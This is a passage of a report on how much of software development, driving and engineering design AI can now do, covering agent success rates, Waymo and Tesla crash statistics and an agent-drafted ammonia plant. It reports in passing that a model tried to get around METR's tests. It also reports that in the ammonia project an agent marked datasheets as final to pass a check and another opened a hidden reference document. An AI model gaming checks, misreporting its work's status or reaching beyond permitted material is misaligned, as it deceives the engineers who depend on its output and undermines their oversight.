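The 19 percent figure is out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably now faster with AI, but that it couldn't measure the gain properly. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the experiment would have understated AI's benefits.

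### Which parts of the job still need a person

The best evidence on separate parts of the job comes from OpenAI, which reports how often agents succeed without help at different kinds of task. Its researchers are an unusual group, but much of their work is software development.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed by themselves |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
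| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents write some kinds of code better than others. They do well when the instructions are clear, the change is fairly self-contained and tests can check it, and a person often needs only to review the result of such work. Systems that serve customers are harder, probably because the code has to be fast, work with many other components and handle conditions that are difficult to reproduce in a test. Agents can also write tests, but someone has to make sure that the tests check the right things, especially given that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around METR's tests.

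Working out what software should do still depends heavily on people. Nearly every coding test supplies the instructions, so it doesn't measure this step. METR left more of the step to the models by asking them to design useful evaluations, and they failed. OpenAI's staff say that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who work on the early stages of training developed solutions together with an agent. There are signs that this is changing. In Anthropic's publicity, an engineer at the online shopping company Shopify says Fable 5.2 is good at refining a loose idea, though he still decides when the idea is ready to build.

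Agents are further along in design. The operating system required many technical decisions, and the agents made enough good ones for it to work. But a design also has to suit the people who will maintain it for years, which can't be tested in an eight-day project.

Agents can review each other's code and catch many mistakes, as they did on that project. When the result matters, a person still has to decide what to merge, because the best score on FrontierCode is below 50 percent and a reviewing agent may misunderstand the instructions in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Review could therefore become the largest part of the job, and it is hard to do well without having written a lot of code.

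In release and maintenance, agents are already useful for monitoring systems and reporting problems. They are much less dependable at starting something complicated, where a bad decision can affect every user at once. Many companies would want a person to approve a release even if agents made fewer mistakes than people, though that would limit adoption rather than capability.

None of these gaps looks permanent. One OpenAI researcher believed they were better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. For now, AI can do well over half of the programming on many projects but cannot do a typical developer's whole job. The jobs of the 1.7 million software developers in the United States therefore do not yet count toward the seventy percent if AI must do the whole job, though many probably would if it had to do only half the tasks.

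## Driving

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake by itself. Such cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 American metropolitan areas and several Chinese cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the places where it has published results. But only about one in every 16,000 miles of American driving is driverless, and no system can yet drive everywhere a person can.

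### How a self-driving system works

A self-driving car has to get nearly every decision right the first time, whereas a coding agent can run a program, see it fail and try again. For example, the car may have to decide what to do when it is coming up behind a cyclist and a parked delivery van blocks the lane ahead of them both.

The car's sensors first collect raw data. Cameras capture colours, signs and brake lights, and radar measures how fast things are moving. Many cars also have lidar, which sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away.

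Neural networks then turn the data into a picture of the scene, with the position, size and speed of the cyclist, the van and everything else nearby. Next, the software predicts what will happen. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might stop behind it, so the software gives each possibility a probability. A planner compares paths the car could take, weighing the risk of a collision against traffic law, comfort and progress, and might slow the car to let the cyclist go first. Finally, the control software converts the plan into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second, because a car going 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres every second.

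Engineers can inspect and test each of these steps separately, but errors in one step carry over to the next. If the software mistakes the cyclist for a signpost, it will predict that the cyclist will stay still, and even a perfect planner will choose a dangerous path.

### Lidar and maps, or cameras alone

Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar, and compares what they detect with a detailed map it made in advance. Tesla relies on cameras and trains its software "end to end", meaning a neural network learns to turn images into driving commands without separately built steps in between. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025) describes the Austin launch as the first significant test of that combination in fully autonomous vehicles.

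Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, while a camera system has to infer distance from images. A map also shows junctions before the car's sensors can detect them. But sensors cost money, and someone has to keep the maps up to date. An end-to-end system could in principle learn to drive on any road from enough examples, but engineers find it harder to work out why it made a particular mistake.

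The two approaches have become more alike. Waymo also uses large neural networks, and Tesla restricts its driverless service to mapped zones. The cost argument against lidar is also weakening. According to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), the Chinese company Pony AI, which uses lidar, cut the cost of the parts in its latest self-driving kit by 70 percent. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) says that the company first trains its software in basic driving skills and then uses reinforcement learning in simulations of difficult traffic. The company argues that reinforcement learning lets the software go beyond what it could learn from recordings of people driving.

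Waymo's record is much longer than Tesla's, so there is better evidence that a car can drive safely with lidar and maps than with cameras alone. This does not show that a car with only cameras can't drive safely.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What a person has to do |
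|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it can't go on | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold |
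| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | Nothing |

Only Level 4 and Level 5 systems can replace a driver, since Level 3 still requires a person at the wheel. Nobody offers Level 5. Waymo's service is at Level 4, and Electrek reports that Tesla certified its own robotaxis as Level 4 in Texas.

The same model of car can run at different levels of automation. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* attributes four of them to the driverless service and four to Level 2 tests, where a test driver sat at the wheel, so we can learn little from the total about how well the car drives by itself. None of the driverless cars was going faster than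 about 5 miles an hour. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in the tests, one of them on a motorway in Philadelphia at more than 50 miles an hour.

The set conditions in Levels 3 and 4 are the system's operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it is designed to work. A claim that a system can drive means that it can drive within that domain. For example, Aurora (2026), an American developer of driverless lorries, reports that bad weather constrained its driverless work in Texas about 40 percent of the time in 2025. Its lorries could drive between Texan cities that year, but a haulage firm could not have relied on them every day. Aurora has since approved its system for rain, fog and heavy wind.

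Tesla's robotaxis keep mainly to low-speed routes in parts of each city where they operate and mostly avoid motorways, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). Tesla says it may let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside those areas.

A service area is better understood as showing where a company is prepared to rely on its system than as an exact map of what the software can do. When Waymo extended its Nashville service as far as the zoo in October 2026, for example, the cars could probably already drive there. A company may hold back because it has too few cars or hasn't finished its safety checks.

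### Driverless taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo has the largest driverless service in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and expanded again in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*).

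Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. At 500,000 rides a week, each car would make about 20 trips a day. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses firmer figures from California's regulator to put Waymo's driverless rides in the state at 1,528,823 in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

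| Company | Where it operates | Vehicles | Rides or driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas | More than 3,600 (estimate, September) | Over 500,000 paid rides a week; 271.3 million miles to June |
| Tesla | Seven US markets, six of them without a driver | 1,507 registered in Texas (November) | 3.1 million miles from 22 January to 18 October |
| Baidu | 30 cities (October) | | |
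| Pony AI | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and other cities | 2,768 (September) | |
| WeRide | More than 60 cities in 13 countries (July) | More than 1,800 | |

Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. In July 2026, it claimed only 380,000 miles without one (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). By 18 October the total was 3.1 million, about two thirds of it in Austin, according to Tesla's first robotaxi safety report (cited in TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026). Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas on 19 November (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

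In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has a driver in every car. TecnoAndroid attributes this purely to regulation, but Waymo runs without drivers there under the same state rules. California evidently allows driverless service by companies with the right permits, which Tesla doesn't yet have.

Vehicle registrations can also mislead. On 17 November, Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders.

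The figures for Baidu and WeRide come from Huxiu, and WeRide's count may include vehicles other than taxis. Pony AI's area in Guangzhou covers more than 1,000 square kilometres, and the company aims to have 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026), Pony AI also began fully driverless test rides with invited passengers in Zagreb in September.

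### Driverless lorries

Driverless lorries are much less common, even though motorways have fewer pedestrians and junctions than city streets. A loaded lorry at motorway speed takes a long time to stop, so it has to recognise hazards from much further away. It also can't simply stop in its lane when its software can't determine what to do.

Aurora's trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a driver by January 2026. If a long-distance driver covers 100,000 miles a year, that is two and a half years' work for one person. Aurora reported no collisions for which its system was responsible, but many human drivers also go two and a half years without causing a collision.

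The company tripled its network to ten routes in February, including one between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border. Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Investor presentation summary* (2026) lists 12 routes and seven customers by mid-year, with more than 200 driverless lorries expected by the end of the year. But in October management said hardware delays had slowed assembly and that it hoped to reach its target production rate by early December, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

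Some self-driving lorries have had a person in the cab. Aurora (2025) planned to start hauling freight without a "partner-requested observer" in the second quarter of 2026, using a new model of lorry. If the observer never touches the controls, the system is still driving by itself, but the haulage firm saves no labour while the observer is there.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. The table shows how many crashes of each type Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault, and how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Waymo publishes the reductions for the first three rows, and the counts are calculated from them.

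| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could account for some of the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three goes up to about 8.8, and even at that count, Waymo would have 85 percent fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark.

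The human benchmark matters as much as Waymo's own crash count. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, and leave out motorways and vehicles other than passenger cars. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but would look twice as bad if compared with the number of crashes per mile.

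The researchers adjust for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises the estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82. The researchers don't apply the correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

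Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the paper's results as 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 percent fewer with cyclists, and 96 percent fewer at intersections. The newer figures haven't been peer reviewed, but they are very similar and cover nearly five times as many miles. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 that caused injuries and human drivers would have had 169.

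One objection is that the researchers work for Waymo, whose cars they are assessing. Outsiders can check much of the work, because Waymo publishes the data behind its results and the crash reports come from a federal database. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, a reposted article from The Verge, reports that some safety advocates also question how Waymo presents its technology to the public.

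A second objection is that the comparison uses average drivers, who include drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones. The job-share threshold requires a comparison with people who hold the job, and professional drivers may well be safer than average. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The nearest substitute is a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars, which have better safety features. The comparison with recent cars accounts for the age of the cars but not for the skill of professional drivers.

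Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, so there are fewer people in them to get hurt. This probably lowers the injury figures somewhat, but it can't explain why there are fewer crashes in which airbags open. The remaining gaps are mostly in the data. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, has too few motorway miles to analyse, and has results only from places with little snow. Its count of serious injuries could be slightly low, because it marks a case as unknown when it can't get the police report in time.

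Insuring one of Pony AI's latest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. Premiums are evidence of risk because an insurer that underestimated it would lose money, but they also depend on repair costs and coverage.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to compare the death rates of driverless cars and human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States.

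If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). We want n to be large enough that a car as dangerous as the human average would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

At nearly 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026. But its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drives badly, but Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With two deaths instead of none, the distance required rises to about 578 million miles.

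Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer. The margin of error for a count of N deaths is roughly 1.96 ÷ √N, so an estimate within 20 percent of the true rate needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, which is why the results for serious injuries are important.

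Tesla reports no injuries and no opened airbags in its 3.1 million driverless miles, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 crashes that opened airbags. By the same arithmetic, when we observe no events, the true average could still be as high as about three. If Tesla's estimate for human drivers is fair, this is good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than people, at most about a third as many. The evidence on airbags is weaker, because three is not much less than 4.1. Human drivers would have hit an average of only about 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists over that distance, so Tesla's record of hitting none is almost no evidence either way.

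Critics of Tesla have used weak comparisons too. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) drew on reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Fortune (2026) reports that Electrek used those crashes to calculate a rate of one every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. But in one of the crashes, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile an hour. Robotaxi companies have to report such contacts, which most human drivers would never report.

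### School buses, power cuts and emergency scenes

Crash statistics miss bad driving that doesn't end in a collision. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Some happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo issued a recall, which changed the software without taking the cars off the road. According to TecnoAndroid, NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's robotaxis have broken speed limits near schools.

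In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Verge article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev, the car was going about 17 miles an hour when it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 by the time it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so braking removed nearly nine tenths of it. Investigators have the harder task of judging whether a careful driver who saw children outside a school would have been going slower than 17 miles an hour before braking.

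During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out, holding up other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said the cars were designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. It said there were so many requests at once that responses were slow.

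Emergency scenes also require a driver to understand unusual situations, such as a firefighter waving cars back or a hose lying across the road. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars got in its way. That October, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car braked, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, apparently without recognising that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned the company, later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

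Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and block fire engines, but they make these mistakes individually. Thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, so a good average record in ordinary traffic is only weak evidence of how a fleet will behave in a power cut or an evacuation. Shared software also has an advantage, since a successful update corrects the mistake in every car.

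### Remote assistance

Waymo's car can ask a person for help when it doesn't understand what it sees. The person might tell it that a road is closed or which lane to use, but the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo says that an independent audit found its cars autonomous by the industry's standards. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that Tesla's claim to Level 4 is doubtful because recent crash reports include five interventions by its remote operators. The strength of that argument depends on whether the operators were advising the cars or driving them.

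Companies seldom disclose how many vehicles each remote assistant serves. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 on duty at any time. It had about 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant. If each of those cars would otherwise have needed a driver, remote assistance offsets only about 2 percent of the labour saved.

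That ratio works only if the cars don't all need help at once. If each answer takes 30 seconds, seventy assistants can give 8,400 answers an hour, or nearly three for each car. If a power cut led 1,000 cars to each request help every two minutes, the assistants would receive 30,000 requests an hour, more than three times what they could handle. Waymo could hire more people, but software that needs help less often would solve the problem more cheaply.

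### The driverless share of American driving

An earlier edition of Waymo's safety data gives 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, so its cars drove about 50.7 million miles between April and June. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about 800 billion in an average quarter. Waymo's share was therefore:

50.7 million ÷ 800 billion ≈ 0.006%

That is about one mile in 16,000. Counting Tesla and Aurora would add little, since their totals are in the low millions of miles or less. The figures leave out some cities where Waymo has opened, and driverless fleets have grown since June. But even if driverless mileage has doubled, the share is still about a hundredth of one percent.

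People drive most miles in their own cars, so this comparison is weak evidence about employment. If a full-time taxi driver covers 40,000 miles a year, Waymo's cars did as much driving in the spring of 2026 as about 5,000 such drivers, equivalent to about 0.1 percent of the country's 4.4 million driving jobs.

These figures measure adoption, and the small share doesn't mean the cars drive badly. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the finance chief of ride-hailing company Lyft expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale, which he blames on hardware, regulation, operational problems and public hostility to AI. Only some of these obstacles concern what the software can do.

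### What drivers do besides driving

Robotaxis still leave work for people. In Nashville, Lyft's staff maintain, charge and clean Waymo's cars, jobs that a self-employed taxi driver would do or pay for. A driver also lifts suitcases, folds wheelchairs, helps frail passengers to the door and notices when someone is ill. Many passengers need none of this, so in the areas it serves, Waymo can do nearly all of a typical taxi trip. It can't do the whole job of a driver whose regular customers are hospital patients.

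Lorry drivers inspect their vehicles, secure loads, sign for deliveries, refuel, and deal with breakdowns and roadside inspections. Some also load and unload. Aurora avoids many of these tasks by running between fixed sites, where other people can prepare the lorry before it leaves and take charge of it when it arrives. This suits long-distance freight better than deliveries to building sites, where the driver may have to find the foreman and decide where it's safe to unload.

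A self-driving van would save little labour in parcel delivery. If a courier spends half the day driving and half carrying parcels to doors, automating the driving could save at most half the labour, and in practice less, because the courier would still have to ride in the van between stops. A school bus driver also has to keep order and make sure small children get off safely, so a district might still want an adult on a driverless bus.

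The number of driving jobs that count toward the seventy percent depends on where the driving is done as well as on the tasks. AI can already do most of a taxi driver's job in central Phoenix, but nobody has shown that it can do the same job in a snowy town in Minnesota. If an occupation counts only if AI can do the whole job everywhere people now do it, no large driving occupation qualifies yet.

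## Engineering design of products, plants and processes

Engineering design is the work of deciding what to build in enough detail for other people to build it. A mistake in the design of a chemical plant may stay hidden until the plant starts up years later, so engineers spend a lot of their time checking their designs. AI agents can now draft most of the documents for a well-known kind of plant for a few hundred dollars, and Anthropic reports that its latest model has designed circuit boards that worked without corrections. There is much less evidence that AI can tell whether a design is safe and suits its site.

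### How engineers design a chemical plant

Process design turns a method of making a chemical into a specification for a plant. One example is the design of a plant for ammonia, the starting material for most nitrogen fertiliser.

Engineers first choose a production route. Ammonia needs hydrogen, which can come from natural gas, coal, or water split by electricity, and the best choice depends on prices, emissions rules and the site. They then draw a flowsheet, a diagram of the main equipment and the streams between them. In a natural-gas plant, the first units strip out sulphur, react the gas with steam and air to produce hydrogen and nitrogen, and remove the carbon oxides. A high-pressure loop then combines the hydrogen and nitrogen into ammonia.

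Mass and energy balances show how much material and heat goes through each unit. Making 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day takes about 1,234 tonnes of nitrogen and 266 tonnes of hydrogen. Only about a quarter of the gas reacts on each pass through the reactor, so the plant separates out the ammonia and sends the rest back through. If no gas escaped, the reactor would have to handle about four times as much gas as enters the loop. Engineers use these flows to size the reactors, pumps, pipes and heat exchangers.

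Engineers then draw the piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which show every pipe, valve and measuring instrument. They also decide how the controls will work, such as which temperature reading adjusts which fuel valve, and what shuts down the furnace if that control fails. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or reversed. Engineers make rough cost estimates from the start so that they can drop bad ideas early, and produce the full estimate late in the process. A problem at any step can send them back to an earlier one.

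### How engineers design a mechanical product

The steps for a mechanical product are similar. Suppose a company needs a bracket to hold an electric motor. It might have to carry 500 newtons, bend by less than half a millimetre and cost under $5. An engineer draws the geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software, then simulates the stresses by dividing the shape into thousands of small elements and calculating the forces between them. The engineer also produces drawings with details for the workshop, such as the material and how far each dimension may be off. The company then makes a prototype and tests it, perhaps by shaking it for a week.

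Process engineers depend more than product engineers on calculation, hazard reviews and experience with similar designs, because a company can afford to break ten brackets to find the best one but can't afford to build ten full-size ammonia plants.

### Sizing a heat exchanger

A heat exchanger passes heat from one fluid to another through a metal wall. Suppose a plant has to cool 2 kilograms of water a second from 80 to 50 °C, using cooling water that arrives at 25 °C and leaves at 40 °C. How large does the wall have to be?

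We first need the duty, which is the heat that the hot water has to lose each second. Changing the temperature of a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.18 kilojoules, so:

Q = 2 × 4.18 × (80 − 50) ≈ 251 kW

Heat flows faster where the temperature difference is larger. If the two streams flow in opposite directions, the difference is 40 degrees at one end (80 − 40) and 25 degrees at the other (50 − 25). The correct average is the log-mean temperature difference:

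ΔT = (40 − 25) ÷ ln(40 ÷ 25) ≈ 31.9 K

If each square metre of wall passes 800 watts for every degree of difference, the area is:

A = 251,000 ÷ (800 × 31.9) ≈ 9.8 m²

An AI can do this calculation easily and check it in several ways. The cooling water must gain the 251 kW that the hot water loses, which takes 4 kg of cooling water a second. The average temperature difference between the streams must be between 25 and 40 K. If both streams flowed in the same direction, that average would fall to 26.4 K and the area would rise to about 11.9 m², which is why engineers usually prefer opposite directions.

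The formula leaves out fouling, the buildup of dirt and scale on the wall. If the deposits add a resistance of 0.0002 m²K/W on each side, the exchanger needs about 13 m², a third more than the first answer. The design may also need a relief valve, because if someone shuts the valves on the cooling-water side while hot water keeps flowing, the trapped water heats up, expands and can burst the exchanger. The layout has to leave room for a crew to pull out the tubes and clean them.

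Conditions at the site can completely change the design. The cooling tower may not have 4 kilograms of water a second to spare, or the company may have an unused 14 m² exchanger in a warehouse. The arithmetic is easy, but an engineer has to know which questions to ask, and the answers may be in old maintenance records or known only to the people who run the plant. Someone also has to sign the design.

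### Searching for the best flowsheet

Once engineers can calculate what a flowsheet costs, a computer can search for a cheaper one. In mathematical optimisation, they begin with a superstructure, a flowsheet that contains every option they want to consider, such as three kinds of reactor and two ways to separate the product. Let y be the yes-or-no choices about which units to include, and x the flows, temperatures and sizes. The problem is then:

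minimise f(x, y), subject to h(x, y) = 0 and g(x, y) ≤ 0

Here f is the cost, h represents the mass and energy balances, and g represents limits such as the highest safe pressure. Thirty yes-or-no choices give over a billion combinations, but the software can skip most of them. It calculates the lowest cost that any flowsheet in a group could have, and drops the whole group if it has already found a cheaper design. For some problems, this can prove that the superstructure contains no better design, but the software can't find an option that nobody included in the superstructure.

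Reinforcement learning can design a flowsheet without a superstructure. The program adds one unit at a time, and a simulator then calculates the finished flowsheet's profit, which serves as the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, the program gets better at choosing units that lead to profitable designs, but if the reward leaves out safety, training won't favour safe designs. *CRAFTS* (2026), a paper on agents for chemical process simulation, cites work that combined reinforcement learning with IDAES, a process-modelling framework, to automate the conceptual design of energy and chemical systems.

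### Language models that run process simulators

Engineers usually calculate the balances with a simulator such as Aspen Plus or the free program DWSIM. Recycle loops complicate this because what enters the ammonia reactor depends on what left it. The simulator starts with an estimate of the recycled stream, calculates the loop, and repeats until the estimate and the result agree. If they never agree, an engineer has to work out why.

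An agent can do this work much as it writes code, by preparing the input, running the simulator, reading the error message and trying again. *Context is all you need* (2026) divides the work between two agents. One has tools for thermodynamic calculations and plans the process unit by unit, and the other turns the plan into valid input for the simulator Chemasim.

*Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) connected a model to AVEVA Process Simulation, another commercial simulator. The agent built flowsheets from a single prompt and through conversation, but it oversimplified and made calculation errors, so the paper concludes that experts still have to oversee it. *Context is all you need* describes what seems to be the same work as using Claude Sonnet 4.0, a model from 2025. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

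### A draft ammonia plant for $224

Most studies of this kind stop at the flowsheet and its simulation. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), Artur Schweidtmann, a chemical engineer at Delft University of Technology, tested whether agents could take a design much further. Their task was to design a plant near Rotterdam that makes 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day from natural gas. All the agents used Claude Opus 5.5. They had calculation software, 109 short instruction files on engineering tasks, and a program that checks the design files against 466 rules, such as whether a pipe has the same diameter in the pipe list and on the piping and instrumentation diagram.

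After a 40-minute concept stage, the agents worked for about 27 hours and produced a working simulation, 14 sheets of piping and instrumentation diagrams, controls, equipment datasheets, a 3D layout, a draft hazard and operability study, relief calculations and a cost estimate. The design sessions cost $224 in model fees, excluding the coordinating agent and anyone's time. Schweidtmann intervened eight times, including the original brief, mostly to set limits and make decisions the agents referred to him.

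The result looks plausible because the pressure in the loop, the share of gas that reacts on each pass and the carbon dioxide from the process are within published ranges for ammonia plants. One agent opened a reference document that was supposed to stay hidden, so the comparison was not completely blind. The agents estimated that the plant's ammonia would cost €688 a tonne, compared with an assumed €439 for imports, which is a reason not to build it.

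But no independent engineer has reviewed the design, three of its eight relief valves still have no required capacity specified, and no team has met to go through the HAZOP. Other agents reviewed the work and sent it back 13 times. They found real engineering mistakes. For some heat exchangers, for example, nobody had considered what would happen if a tube burst. They also caught an agent that had marked datasheets as final to get them past a check. The reviewers used the same model as the designers, however, so they may miss the same kinds of mistakes.

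Schweidtmann tested the automatic checks by planting faults in the design. The checks caught all 19 faults that targeted known rules, but identified only 4 of the 12 that a separate agent invented without seeing the rules. They raised no warning when a valve was changed to open, instead of close, if its power failed. The program reported only that something had changed when a relief valve was set to open above the pressure its vessel was designed for, and when ordinary carbon steel was used in a drum at −33 °C, where it can turn brittle.

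He also asked an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20 percent. In 49 minutes, and for $8.55, it updated 128 of the 161 files the change was expected to affect, and the checks reported no errors. But the pipes and equipment were still the old size. Pushing 20 percent more through the same pipe raises the flow speed by 20 percent and the pressure lost to friction by roughly 44 percent, and 36 pipes were now over their speed limits. The agent noted this in its report, but no rule compared flows with pipe sizes, so an engineer who looked only at the error count would have thought the design was finished.

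Making ammonia from natural gas is also one of the best-documented processes in chemical engineering. The project shows that agents can develop a familiar design across many linked documents. It is little evidence of how they would do with a new process, because the models' training data would include less about it and the data needed for the calculations may not exist.

### Drawing and reading piping diagrams

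For years, programs have generated piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) from fixed rules, and newer models learn from existing diagrams to complete partial ones. According to Schweidtmann, these methods produce part of a design but not the decisions behind it. His agents instead wrote the diagrams in DEXPI, a standard format that stores each valve and connection as data, so that other software could compare them with the equipment lists.

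Many existing plants have their P&IDs only as images, which software has to read before it can help change the plant. Prasad and Mahapatra (2026), in *SynthPID*, report that engineering drawings are proprietary and that researchers share a single public test set of 12 annotated images. They trained a model entirely on artificial diagrams that imitate the structure of real plants. It scored 63.8 percent at finding the connections between components, compared with about 33 percent when training used earlier artificial diagrams, which scattered symbols at random. *Case Study* (2025) describes a system for digitising gas plants whose developers also had too few real diagrams and had to make artificial ones.

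Once a diagram is machine-readable, a language model can answer questions about it. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) presents a chat program that does this. In March, the paper still listed automatic correction and help with HAZOPs as long-term aims. By November, Schweidtmann's agents were drafting HAZOP entries, though nobody has established how good those entries are.

### Text-to-CAD

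In text-to-CAD, a person describes a part and a language model writes a program that draws it. For a simple plate, the program might draw a 60 by 40 millimetre rectangle, stretch it to 8 millimetres thick, and cut two holes. The program can run without errors and still produce the wrong part, for example with a hole too close to the edge.

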